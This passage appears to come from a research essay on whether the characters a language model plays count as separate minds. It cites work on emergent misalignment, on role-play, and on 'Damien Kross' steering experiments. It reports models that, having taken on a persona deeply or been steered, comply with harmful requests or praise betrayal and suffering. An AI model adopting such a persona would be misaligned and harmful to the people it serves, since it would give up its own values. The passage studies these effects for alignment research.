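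Many characters a model plays are probably too shallow to count as separate minds. Beckmann and Butlin discuss work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly played historical figures such as Charles Darwin without much change in their internal representations of what is true. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. Similarly, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply complies with them. In *The Assistant Axis*, a Llama model playing an engineer still described itself as a large language model, and denied being one only when the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona.

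This matters for interpreting the Damien Kross results, because Kross may have been only a role. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma, with the Kross prompt in place, what makes a meaningful life. It declined to play a sadist and recommended empathy and contribution. After they steered it along the preference direction, it praised betrayal and suffering. If the assistant was playing Kross all along, the reversal shows how a model represents the wants of a villain it is writing, and the assistant's own values may not have changed. If Kross had replaced the assistant, the reversal shows one subject's preferences replacing another's. Checking whether the model's judgements of truth and harm also changed under the prompt would help decide between these readings.

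Developers could also make the question simpler. Beckmann and Butlin note that if training made every persona except the assistant inaccessible, the model-persona view would assign one mind to each model, and it would hardly matter whether we attributed the values to the assistant or the model. Emergent misalignment shows that other personas were still accessible in the models in those experiments.
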